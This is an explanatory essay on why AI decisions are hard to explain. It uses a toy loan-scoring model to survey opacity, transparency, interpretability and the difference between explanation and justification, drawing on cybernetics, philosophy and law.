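# The black box problem in AI decision-making: why machine decisions are hard to explain and what explaining them takes

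## What a black box is and why people and machines are both called one

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but whose inner workings the observer either cannot see or cannot understand. The term comes from electrical engineering, but people now use it mostly for artificial intelligence, especially AI systems that make or advise on decisions about people. The black box problem in AI is the difficulty of explaining those decisions to the people they affect and, often, to the engineers who built the system.

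Suppose two banks refuse the same person a loan. At the first, a loan officer read her file, thought about it for ten minutes and said no. At the second, a computer program, the model, turned the same file into a score below the bank's cut-off. The applicant knows what went in, because she filled in the form, and what came out, but neither bank has shown her how the form led to the refusal. The officer may give a reason if she asks, though how well people can report their own reasons has to be tested by experiment. The second bank may send a letter giving a reason, but she can check that reason no better than the officer's.

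Müller (2020) gives several examples of AI decisions in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*: a declined credit card, a denial of bail and a donor organ that goes to another patient. He writes that the person affected often has no way of knowing how the system reached its output, and that if the system learned from data, even an expert typically does not know. This is usually called opacity, which means that a system is hard for a particular person to understand, whether because of secrecy, the person's lack of skill or the system's complexity.

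### The sealed box

"Black box" also means the flight recorder that investigators recover from a crashed aeroplane. The legal scholar Pasquale uses the term in both senses, because firms track people ever more closely, as a flight recorder tracks a plane, and do so by methods that those people cannot inspect.

*Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* (Meskhidze, 2021) follows the circuit theorist Vitold Belevitch in tracing the term "black box" to 1921 and to the two-port network, a circuit with two pairs of external terminals. Four numbers, the voltage and the current at each port, describe such a circuit completely from the outside, whatever sits between the terminals. The term became common later, around the radar research of the Second World War. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) recounts how, in the 1950s and 1960s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication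 in animals and machines, borrowed the idea from engineers and applied it in a range of sciences, including the study of the human brain.

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the black box problem its classic form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer has a sealed box with input and output terminals. He can apply any voltage or shock to the inputs, observe what he can at the outputs, and must then deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby says this sometimes happened literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it back for repair or scrap it.

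The method is to keep a record of what is done to the box and what it does. Ashby imagines a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 he hits a button by accident and the box warms up by 20°C. Once the record is long enough, he sorts it to see what followed each combination of input setting and box state. If the same combination always led to the same result, he has a table that predicts the box. If it did not, either his record is missing a variable or he must settle for predicting averages. The same two possibilities arise when a loan officer approves a file on Monday and refuses an identical one on Friday.

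According to Ashby, everything an observer can learn from outside is a rearrangement of the record, and the record does not settle what is inside. Suppose a circuit has to conduct when, and only when, two relays are both switched on. Two contacts in a row will do it, but so will an indefinitely large number of other networks, a result Ashby credits to Claude Shannon. He also describes a mechanical device, a heavy wheel turning in liquid on the end of a spring, and an electrical one made from a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With the right values, the two give identical outputs for any sequence of inputs, so no number of tests could tell them apart if the middle of each were covered. Similarly, two loan officers could approve and refuse exactly the same files through quite different reasoning, and nobody could discover this from their decisions alone.

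### People as boxes

Ashby meant the term to cover more than electrical equipment. His examples include a clinician who infers what has gone wrong in a patient's brain from tests and speech, a child learning to work a door handle, and a psychiatric interview, in which questions are the input and answers the output. He eventually claimed that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes". Even a bicycle is one, because the rider cannot see the forces between atoms that hold the metal together. That may be true, but if bicycles, loan officers and neural networks all qualify, the label doesn't distinguish between them or settle whether anyone needs to look inside.

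Psychologists had been treating people this way for decades. Behaviourism, a leading school from about the 1920s to mid-century, studied what organisms do and left out what they think. John Watson, one of its founders, wanted psychology to predict reactions from stimuli and infer stimuli from reactions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*. In the standard experiment, a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on, food appears, and the rat becomes more likely to press it again. Behaviourists explain this using only the light, the food and the rat's history. *Steps Toward an Integrative Clinical Systems Psychology* calls this a "black box conception" of the mind and attributes its appeal to the promise of greater objectivity.

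B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, accepted that people have inner states. In 1953 he objected that these states were "not relevant" to the kind of analysis he wanted, because explaining behaviour by mental activity leaves the mental activity unexplained. He later wrote that one could not adequately treat an organism simply as a black box, since what happens to it changes something inside it that affects its later behaviour.

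Behaviourism lost influence largely because stimulus and response were not enough to explain behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out in 1959 that young children understand and produce sentences they have never heard, which no history of rewards seems able to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other critics argued that behaviour depends on how a person represents the situation. For example, an officer who used to read a gap in employment as idleness, and now reads it as parental leave, will decide differently on the same form. Cognitive scientists went back to forming hypotheses about what happens inside the head.

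Skinner left the inside out on purpose, which is different from being unable to see it. Meskhidze distinguishes a black box, an object whose workings the investigator does not know, from black-boxing, a method in which the investigator sets aside details that do not affect the question or that are another specialist's job. She calls this the method of ignoration, an old name from physics. A bank manager who only wants to know how many of an officer's loans go bad can properly ignore the officer's reasoning, but an applicant the officer refused has not chosen to ignore it.

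Meskhidze's own example is cosmology, where researchers use machine learning to fill in the gaps between simulations of the universe that take a lot of computing power. She argues that the learning programs are not black boxes there, because the researchers already know the physics in the simulations. Lending is a harder case because banks have no comparable theory of how borrowers behave.

### From written rules to trained models

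What the second bank's program looks like inside depends on how the bank made it. Suppose it uses this rule:

Score = 30 + 30 for steady income + 10 for a long time at one address + 20 more if both hold − 40 for a past default

The applicant has a steady income, has lived at one address for a long time, and has a past default, meaning that she failed to repay an earlier loan. These three facts are the input factors. Her score is 30 + 30 + 10 + 20 − 40 = 50. Approval needs 60 points, so the bank refuses her.

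This toy model is open. Anyone who can add can follow it from the form to the refusal, and if an employee wrote it, the bank can ask that employee why a default subtracts 40 points and not 30. A program whose rules are all written by people is called a rule system. Real rule systems can have thousands of rules, and the models that lenders train on data are also larger than this one.

For a trained model, the programmer writes only the form of the calculation and leaves the numbers, called parameters, blank. The toy model has five: 30, 30, 10, 20 and −40. The bank then supplies records of past loans and how each one turned out. A training program starts with arbitrary parameters. It scores the past applicants, measures how far the scores are from what really happened, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats these steps many times. Training could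 have produced the toy model with the same five numbers, and it would be just as easy to follow. But nobody would have chosen the 20, and the bank could explain it only by saying that 20 fitted the old loans.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. This hardly matters in a model with five parameters, since anyone can inspect them, but it matters a great deal in a neural network.

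A neural network is a trained model made of many small calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the results and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Without this adjustment, all the layers together would amount to a single weighted sum of the three input factors, which cannot express a rule like "20 more if both hold".

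A network's activations are the numbers its units compute for a particular input. After training, the parameters stay the same for every applicant, but the activations are computed afresh for each one. The toy model has something like an activation, the yes or no to "do both hold?", which the program must work out before it can add the 20 points. A person chose what that step means. In a neural network, training determines what each unit responds to, and nobody labels it. This is why Müller can say that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used.

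A large language model is a neural network for text, usually with billions of parameters or more. Given some text, it computes a probability for each fragment that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment throughout an enormous quantity of existing text. They then train it on examples of good answers, ratings of answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. A bank could paste the loan application into such a system and ask for a decision. Unlike the toy model, the system would answer in sentences and give reasons if asked, though those reasons may or may not describe the computation behind the decision.

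All this stretches the old meaning of the term, because Ashby's box was sealed. A bank that runs its own neural network can read every parameter, record every activation, and change one entry on an application and run it again as often as it likes. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, who remembers the file from the first reading. Ashby called a condition that an experimenter cannot restore "inaccessible", and organisms that learn were one of his examples. The machine is therefore in one way much less closed than the person, but its owner can have all the numbers and still not understand them. Ashby anticipated this problem with an example from astronomy. A full account of how a cluster of 20,000 stars will move would fill many volumes with tables, and the astronomer who asked for it would find that he had wanted something else, perhaps only whether the cluster will contract into a ball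 or spread into a disc.

Some researchers reject the label. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable through their design, goals, inputs, outputs and outcomes, and that power structures turn them into black boxes. He is right about the toy model, where the applicant cannot see the rule because the bank has not shown it to her. He is also partly right about the neural network, since the bank can always state what it built the network for and check whom it turns down. But Barez and colleagues disagree with his claim that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanism. They write that people do not understand how neural networks work, and they use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what the models can do and what people know about how they do it.

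### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and justification

Arguments about black boxes often go wrong because people use these four words as if they were one.

Transparency is the extent to which people can inspect a system, including its rules, parameters or training data. A bank that publishes its scoring rule is transparent about that rule.

Interpretability is how far a person can follow the system from input to output. A bank could publish every parameter of a large neural network and be transparent without making it interpretable. (The research field of the same name is the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do.)

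An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did, meant for a particular person. An example is "You scored 50, you needed 60, and your past default lowered your score by 40."

A justification is an argument that the decision was right by some standard. For instance, a bank might justify refusing a loan by arguing that people with a past default repay less often and that the law allows it to consider past defaults. An officer who admits to refusing an applicant because of her accent has explained the refusal but has not justified it.

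## Finding out what makes a system hard to explain

An organisation can fail to explain a decision for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell sorts them into three forms of opacity: the organisation may keep its system secret, the person asking may lack the skill to read it, or machine learning may have built it in a way that even experts can't follow. It makes sense to check for them in that order, because an organisation can end secrecy whenever it likes, but there is no general remedy for a system that nobody can follow.

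### Secrecy

Secrecy is the problem if a competent outsider would understand the decision once the bank handed over everything it has. An outsider would understand the toy model, so the bank need only show the applicant the rule. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this kind of opacity "shallow", meaning that the institution could find out the reasons and only the person affected cannot.

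According to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game the system by making themselves look more eligible than they are, and that competitors would copy it. New York City officials have given both reasons for not telling parents how the school admissions lottery works. In the Loomis case, a Wisconsin judge sentenced a man after seeing a commercial risk score whose formula was also secret.

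Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming happens but argue that disclosure makes it a serious threat only under four conditions. The system must rely on imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know. People must be able to change the facts it uses and find doing so worthwhile. And the change must improve their result without making them more deserving. The loan applicant cannot undo a past default, so telling her that it lowers her score by 40 points does not help her game the system. If she learns that steady income earns points and finds a steady job, she has become a better risk. Forging payslips would be gaming, but the bank can check them.

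The trade secret defence is supposed to protect investment in new products by keeping rivals from copying them for free. Cofone and Strandburg find it weak where a public body has paid a company to design a system, because the contract price has already covered the cost of the invention. It is stronger for a lender that built its own model and competes with other lenders. Even then, the lender could show the model to a regulator without revealing it to rivals.

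### Skill and time

Publishing a system's rule may not help people who cannot read it. If the bank published the toy model as program code, the applicant might not understand it, while a neighbour who writes software could tell her within a minute that her application failed because of the default. Burrell calls this form of opacity technical illiteracy. The remedy is to teach people to read such systems, or to give them access to someone who can, such as an auditor or a consumer adviser. More disclosure will not solve the problem. *Seeing without knowing* warns that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

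Experts can lack the time to explain a system as well as the skill. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a person may be competent to understand a model and still be unable to work through all its connections. If the developer retrains the model every few weeks, a review may be out of date before it is finished. A bank using the model could avoid this by keeping one version in place until the review is done.

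So the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another, or clear in March and opaque in April. The philosopher Paul Humphreys allowed for both in the definition that most later writers start from. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was writing about scientific computing, but his definition covers any process:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements.
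- It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

"Epistemically relevant" means, roughly, that the element matters to whether X is entitled to believe the result. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

The word "all" makes the basic definition very strict. Under it, the process is opaque to an applicant who knows four of the toy model's five parameters, just as it is to one who knows none. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This fits the practical problem better, since an applicant may only need to know about the parameter that led the lender to reject her.

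Essential opacity is much harder to establish, because everyone's failure to understand a system so far doesn't prove it. Wood and Rebera call a system opaque "in principle" when no human is in a position to understand it, and they list mathematics that people may not know yet as one cause. But people could learn that mathematics later, so by Humphreys's definition the system would be opaque now without being essentially opaque.

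### The algorithm, the code and the run

Engineers who say they do not understand a system may mean different parts of it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and looks only at what puzzles experts. She describes three things an expert might know about a system, each of which the expert can know without knowing the others.

The algorithm is the general rule the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. In the toy model, it is the scoring formula and the cut-off of 60.

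The code is one way of carrying out that rule, and it can contain errors even when the rule is sound. Suppose the bank counts five years at one address as a long time, but the programmer typed "more than five years". An applicant with a steady income and exactly five years at her address then loses 30 points, and nobody who reads the bank's policy will see why. In a real case that Creel describes, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about.

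The run is what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Perhaps the past default on the applicant's file belongs to another customer with the same name, and without it she would have scored 90. She could not discover this by studying the formula and the code, because both are correct. Creel mentions balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays can flip individual bits of stored data. Creel also mentions scores that predict reoffending from past arrests, which reproduce any racial skew in whom the police arrest.

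Faults in the code, or in how it was run, are often the easiest to find. A second team can rewrite the program from the policy and compare the results, and the bank can log the data and model version used in each run. The bank should do both before attributing the difficulty to machine learning.

With a neural network, though, engineers can have short code and a complete log and still not understand the algorithm the network has learned. Creel distinguishes this algorithm from the training algorithm, which engineers do understand. They can trace every unit's response to an input without being able to say why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributed.

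Creel also disagrees with Humphreys on this point. In earlier work, he had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine every step. Creel replies that speed is not the obstacle, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer goes by too fast to watch, yet anyone can check it afterwards. For a large program, checking every step could take longer than a lifetime, and a person who managed it might still not understand how the steps work together. An auditor could confirm every multiplication in the bank's network and still be unable to tell the applicant why the bank refused her.

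### Why training produces rules that nobody can follow

One cause is that nobody chose the rule the system follows. Nothing in training favours parameters that a reader can understand, and the past cases often do not determine the parameters.

Suppose that the bank's past borrowers without a default all had either both a steady income and a long-standing address or neither. Based on the records, people with both should score 90 and people with neither should score 30. The toy model fits because it adds 30 points for income, 10 for address and 20 for having both, but any three numbers that add up to 60 would fit equally well. Now suppose an applicant has a steady income but has just moved house. The toy model gives her 60 and approves her. If training had put all 60 points on income, she would score 90. If it had put them all on address, she would score 30 and the bank would refuse her. The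 old loans provide no evidence for choosing between these versions. Which one the bank gets may depend on the arbitrary numbers that training started from, so there may be no reason for the choice that anyone could give her.

Interaction is another cause. Input factors interact when the effect of one depends on the others. Here is everything the toy model can do:

| Steady income | Long at one address | Past default | Score | Decision |
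|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 30 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 60 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 40 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 90 | approve |
| no | no | yes | −10 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 20 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 50 | refuse |

A long time at one address adds 10 points for someone without a steady income and 30 for someone with one. So the number of points an address is worth depends on what else is on the applicant's form. The table also shows that the address never changes the decision, which is easy to miss in the formula. The bank approves people who have a steady income and no past default, and refuses everyone else.

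Three yes-or-no factors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases, and every further factor doubles the number. Fifty factors give 2⁵⁰ cases, about 1.1 quadrillion. Reading them all at one per second would take about 36 million years.

The number of cases would not matter if the factors did not interact. A model that only added or subtracted points for each of 50 factors would have just as many cases, but 51 numbers (one per factor and a starting score) would describe them all, because each factor would have the same effect in every case. When factors interact, those 51 numbers are not enough. Fifty factors can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, as well as larger groups, and a neural network can use any of them. Creel draws a similar contrast between today's many-layered networks and the perceptron, an early network that in its original form compares one weighted sum with a threshold. Mathematicians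 have proved what perceptrons can and cannot learn, but such results rarely carry over to many-layered networks.

Networks also use combinations that people don't recognise, which makes the problem worse. A reader can see why "steady income and a long-standing address" might predict repayment, because it suggests a settled life. But a pattern can be useful for prediction without matching any human idea. Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

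Philosophers have illustrated this with an imaginary network that recognises dogs in pictures. It has 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of one pixel, and one of the quantities it relies on is

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where x₁ is the value of the first pixel, and so on. Anyone with a calculator can work this out for a given picture. It just does not stand for an ear, or fur, or anything else with a name, so "the picture scored highly on this quantity" is true and explains nothing to most people. This is only an illustration. Real networks build their quantities from weighted sums and simple adjustments, and researchers have found internal features that do match human concepts, although networks may spread one concept over many units or use one unit for several. A pattern that has no name today may also turn out to have a meaning once somebody studies it.

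A bank with a model like this has to use a simpler model, find a way to study the one it has, or rely on evidence other than an explanation. Publishing the model or training the bank's staff would not solve the problem.

### Whether opacity is a fact or a choice

Müller calls the opacity of trained models "standard" or "black box" opacity. He says it concerns both what experts know now and what they can know even after research, and he attributes it to the method of machine learning.

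Müller's "deep" opacity concerns what a set of data might reveal. Suppose the bank releases its old loan records with the names removed, and a customer asks whether anyone could ever work out which record is hers. The bank can tell her what present methods would recover. Müller argues that it cannot know what future methods will recover, or what the records will reveal when combined with other data, so even a perfect expert could not answer her. A readable model would not solve this problem, because the bank would face the same question if it made all its decisions with the toy model.

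But one remedy Müller describes, differential privacy, suggests that even deep opacity is partly avoidable. An organisation adds a measured amount of random noise to its data or to what it publishes. Suppose the bank wants to know how many customers have ever missed a payment. Each customer secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails answer yes or no at random. If 35% say yes, the true share is about 20%, since half of 20% plus half of 50% is 35%. No single answer proves anything about the person who gave it, and the noise limits what anyone can learn about that person by any method, including methods not yet invented. Müller says that avoiding standard and deep opacity would take massive changes in data science but is not impossible.

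Cofone and Strandburg start from the organisation's incentives. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts for a principal who cannot easily see how well the agent is doing the job. They treat the public as the principal and the decision-maker as the agent. Private lenders count as agents because the law gives them duties to the public, such as the duty not to discriminate. The lender picks the algorithm, so it controls how technically opaque the system is, and it may gain from that opacity. If nobody can see how the model works, it is hard to tell whether the lender spent too little on it or built a bias into it.

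Their example is a program that Amazon developed to screen job applications, which put women at a disadvantage because Amazon had trained it on its own biased hiring record. Automation had moved human discretion from the recruiters to the people who chose the data.

Kroll goes further, writing that when organisations apply learning methods to data without considering what the results should capture, the barrier to understanding is "illusory" and perhaps due to laziness. If bad outcomes follow, he calls this malpractice. This criticism is fair to a bank that never checked what its network had learned, but it doesn't make the network any easier to understand.

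In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that opacity is built into large models but that companies and governments also keep it in place because they value speed and competitive advantage more than explanation.

This seems right, and much of the dispute comes from confusing two questions. Whether anyone can follow a particular network is a question of fact, but the bank decides whether to use it for loans. The bank has plenty of simpler models to choose from if it scores a few dozen facts from a form, but far fewer if it wants a system to read letters and contracts.

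Several kinds of evidence would help to tell unavoidable opacity from the convenient kind:

- *A readable rival.* Someone trains the best directly readable model they can on the same records and compares the errors. If the two do equally well, the bank gave up readability for nothing. If a large gap remains after serious attempts, the complexity is probably doing useful work. (How large the gap usually is remains in dispute.)
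- *Full access for outsiders.* Independent experts get the parameters, the data and plenty of time, then try to predict the model's decisions on new applications or to find a fault that someone has planted. If they succeed, the obstacle was secrecy or lack of effort. If they fail, that supports Müller, though only as regards the methods of the day.
- *What else the bank withholds.* Complexity is no reason to hide what the bank trained the model to predict, where the data came from or how often the model is wrong. Cofone and Strandburg regard deliberate silence about such things as more suspicious than technical opacity.
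- *Who bears the errors.* Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at a system's error profile, which counts wrongly favourable and wrongly unfavourable decisions separately and compares them across groups. An overall error rate of 10% can hide a rate of 3% in one group and 35% in another, if the first group makes up about 78% of applicants.

An uneven error profile does not prove bad faith. A bad loan may cost a bank more than a good loan earns it, so a careful lender will accept some wrong refusals to avoid wrong approvals. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore require the decision-maker to justify the profile or disclose more if it looks suspicious.

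In lending, half of the profile is hard to obtain. A lender learns which borrowers failed to repay, but never which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more intensively. A lender could also approve a small random selection of applicants who fall just below the cut-off and see how many repay.

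## Deciding who needs the explanation and what it must answer

People who ask for an explanation of a decision may want different things, and an answer that satisfies one person can be useless to another. This is true even of the toy model, whose workings are fully visible. The bank can print the whole sum behind the applicant's 50 points, but she will still want to know what she can do about it, and a judge will want to know whether the bank may refuse people on those grounds.

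### Five requests about one refusal

| Who asks | What they want to know | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | What would have to change for me to get the loan? | Without the past default she would have scored 90. Nothing else on the form would have helped. |
| The loan officer | Should I rely on the score in this case? | How often people just below the cut-off repaid when the bank did lend to them, and whether her file holds anything the model ignores, such as an illness that led to the default. |
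| The engineer | Did something go wrong, and where? | The logged sum, the version of the model, and the source of each entry. |
| The regulator | Is the rule lawful for everyone who applies? | What the bank trained the model to predict, and its error rates for different groups. |
| The court | Do the reasons support refusing her? | The bank's lending rule, proof that the default is hers, and an argument that such a default is good enough grounds. |

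The answer the applicant gets is accurate, but she cannot undo a default. In a paper on credit scoring, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) separates changes that would reverse a decision from changes a person can make. A 55-year-old gains little from hearing that the bank would have approved her at 50, but she may be able to cancel some credit cards. With the toy model, the applicant can do little that is useful except check that the default is really hers.

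The regulator needs to see the whole system. Suppose it worries that the points for a long-standing address work against recent immigrants. This applicant's file can't show whether they do, but the table of all eight cases shows that the address never changes the decision. Facts about the whole system can still mislead people about a single case. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight in a model overall, but credit history decided one particular application.

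A court cannot question a program under oath as it can a loan officer. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) therefore proposes that people who challenge an algorithmic decision should be able to test the system, even if they cannot see its internals. For example, a loan applicant could have the bank run the application again without the past default.

### What caused the decision and what would justify it

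Someone who asks "why" may want a cause or a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, meaning one that counts in its favour. But the government's motivating reason, the one it acted on, may be that some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

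Explaining mistaken decisions requires one more category, the explanatory reason. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it. Similarly, if the default on the applicant's file belongs to another customer, the entry explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, whether an officer or a program read the file.

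Lawyers draw much the same distinction, between how a decision arose and why it holds. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what organisations should record when they make decisions, matches the first to explanation and the second to justification. It adds that nobody can contest an input, a rule or an authority that the organisation never recorded.

Górski uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and connect them by an argument, but is not expected to describe the brain activity behind the decision. A judge who relied on an expert cannot simply say that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a scoring system should meet the same standard, and that this kind of justification would help consumers more than a technical explanation.

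He is probably right about what most applicants can use. But a justification can be good and have nothing to do with why the decision was made. An officer who refuses an applicant because of her accent can later cite her past default, and will go on refusing people with the same accent who have never defaulted. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that when institutions explain their choices by citing virtues such as leadership or originality, the words often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Anyone who suspects discrimination therefore needs to know what caused the decision.

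*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) connects the two. People often justify a decision by pointing to facts they consider sufficient for it. Many would say that a very high salary is enough to get a loan, for example, although large debts might outweigh it. To compare such views with what a model does, an applicant needs to know the smallest set of facts that is enough to produce the model's decision. The toy model refuses everyone who has a past default, so for her refusal that set contains only the default. She can now argue that one default should not outweigh a steady income and many years at one address. She would not easily have seen from the sum that the default was enough on its own, because it appears there as one of five numbers.

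The word "justification" is also ambiguous. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), it means the case for using a model on everybody, including whether the model is reliable and its use is fair. Górski uses it to mean an argument about the decision to refuse one person. A bank can justify using a model in general without being able to justify a particular refusal, because a reliable and fair model can still wrongly reject an applicant if somebody else's default is on her file.

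### Describing the loan program in three ways

An explanation also has to be at a level its user can work with. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting a chess computer's moves. All three can be applied to the loan program.

- *The physical stance* relies on the state of the hardware and the laws of nature. From here, the refusal is a series of voltage changes in a processor that ended with a word on a screen.
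- *The design stance* assumes that each part does its job. From here, the program is a scoring rule with a cut-off, and it refuses the applicant because her total falls short.
- *The intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, and works out what it would do given the beliefs and goals it ought to have. The program wants to avoid bad loans and believes that people who have defaulted once may do so again.

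Dennett regarded the choice between them as practical, suggesting the intentional stance for someone playing against the computer, the design stance for someone redesigning it and the physical stance for someone repairing it. In *True Believers* (1981), he noted that anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but that predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

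At the bank, a technician dealing with a flooded server needs the physical stance, and the engineer in the table needs the design stance. The intentional stance may be enough for a loan officer who only wants to predict what the program will do with the next file.

That stance has a known weakness, which Dennett acknowledged: it assumes that the system is well designed. A sensible lender would overlook a default that the bank's own clerical error had caused. The toy model takes off 40 points anyway, and a person who thinks of it as a sensible lender will not see this coming. With a trained network the design stance may not be available either. Dennett observed in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. (Some philosophers argue that intentional explanations are enough for machines because people offer nothing better, which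 is a separate dispute.)

### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller thought that most researchers who built explanation tools relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that experts on a model are badly placed to judge what will help anyone else.

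Miller's main finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. He calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed. When the foil is turning on the air conditioning, the same answer doesn't explain her choice, because being hot is a reason to do either.

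The applicant's question changes with the foil too:

- Why did the bank refuse me and not approve me? Because of the past default.
- Why did I score 50 when my brother, who also has a steady income and a past default, scored 20? Because she has lived at one address for a long time and he has not.
- Why did the bank refuse me this year when it approved me last year? Because the default has appeared on her file since then.
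- Why did the bank refuse me and not offer me a smaller loan? Because it built the program to answer only yes or no.

The bank could truthfully answer one of these questions without answering the one she had in mind. Miller admits that it is hard for a machine to identify the foil, since people often leave it unsaid. But a foil makes explaining easier, because the explainer only has to find the difference between two cases.

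People also select one or two causes from a great many when they explain something, and nobody expects the bank to mention that it sets a cut-off. People also find statistics unsatisfying on their own. If the bank says that applicants with a past default repay less often, few people will be satisfied unless it can also say why.

Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the two are harder to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, as with the toy model. The difference would matter if the bank also offered loans at a higher interest rate. A counterfactual explanation that gave the smallest change needed to alter the outcome might then show the applicant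 how to get the expensive loan, but not why she could not have the ordinary one.

Miller's review is about everyday explanation, so it fits the applicant better than the engineer, who may need the entire log to find a fault. Some of the philosophers he cites deny that every "why" question implies a comparison with an alternative. They think people who ask out of curiosity often want the full chain of causes.

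The person explaining a decision may have a different goal from the person asking about it. Miller observes that if the goal is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true one. A lender has an obvious motive to prefer the more convincing one. So if an applicant finds an explanation short and satisfying, that is no evidence that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the decision.

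### Several properties called interpretability

Lipton noticed that computer scientists kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he concluded that the word covers several properties.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's *algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will always settle on one solution. He distinguishes all three from after-the-fact explanations, which may be useful without describing how the model works.

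The toy model is both simulatable and decomposable. If the bank relabelled the input factors A, B and C, anyone could still do the sum, but the model would no longer be decomposable to an outsider, who could not say what the 40 points were for. A model that adds points for each of 5,000 clearly labelled facts would be decomposable but not simulatable, because nobody has time to work through it.

Researchers still use Lipton's terms, though not always in his sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses them to classify models, and limits the depth of its decision trees (flowcharts of simple questions) to keep the trees simulatable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, defines the properties so that every simulatable model must also be decomposable. The relabelled toy model is not simulatable by that definition, even though a child could calculate its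 score.

### How researchers talk past each other

Researchers have long argued about linear models, which multiply each input factor by a parameter and add up the results. Many prefer them to deep neural networks because they are supposed to be interpretable. Lipton traces this claim to work by Yin Lou and colleagues, among others, who called a model intelligible if its individual parts made sense. He replies that a linear model with enough input factors is harder to work through than a compact network, and that engineers often get good results from linear models only by using heavily processed inputs that mean little to a reader. Even a clearly labelled parameter can mislead. For example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age. The two sides would resolve much of this disagreement if each named the property it cared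 about.

Górski describes a misunderstanding that arose when researchers showed lawyers the output of tools that explain text classifiers by marking the fragments of text that mattered most to the classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of it. The marked fragments showed which words the model relied on, but a lawyer wants to know what supports the conclusion, so more accurate highlighting would not have helped.

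Inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. In Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, "transparency" means telling people that they are dealing with AI, while Lipton uses it to mean understanding the mechanism. A bank's lawyer and its engineer could therefore agree that the loan system is transparent when the bank has only added a notice to its website. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) warn that people use these terms interchangeably. They later corrected the chapter because it had presented another paper's definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability.

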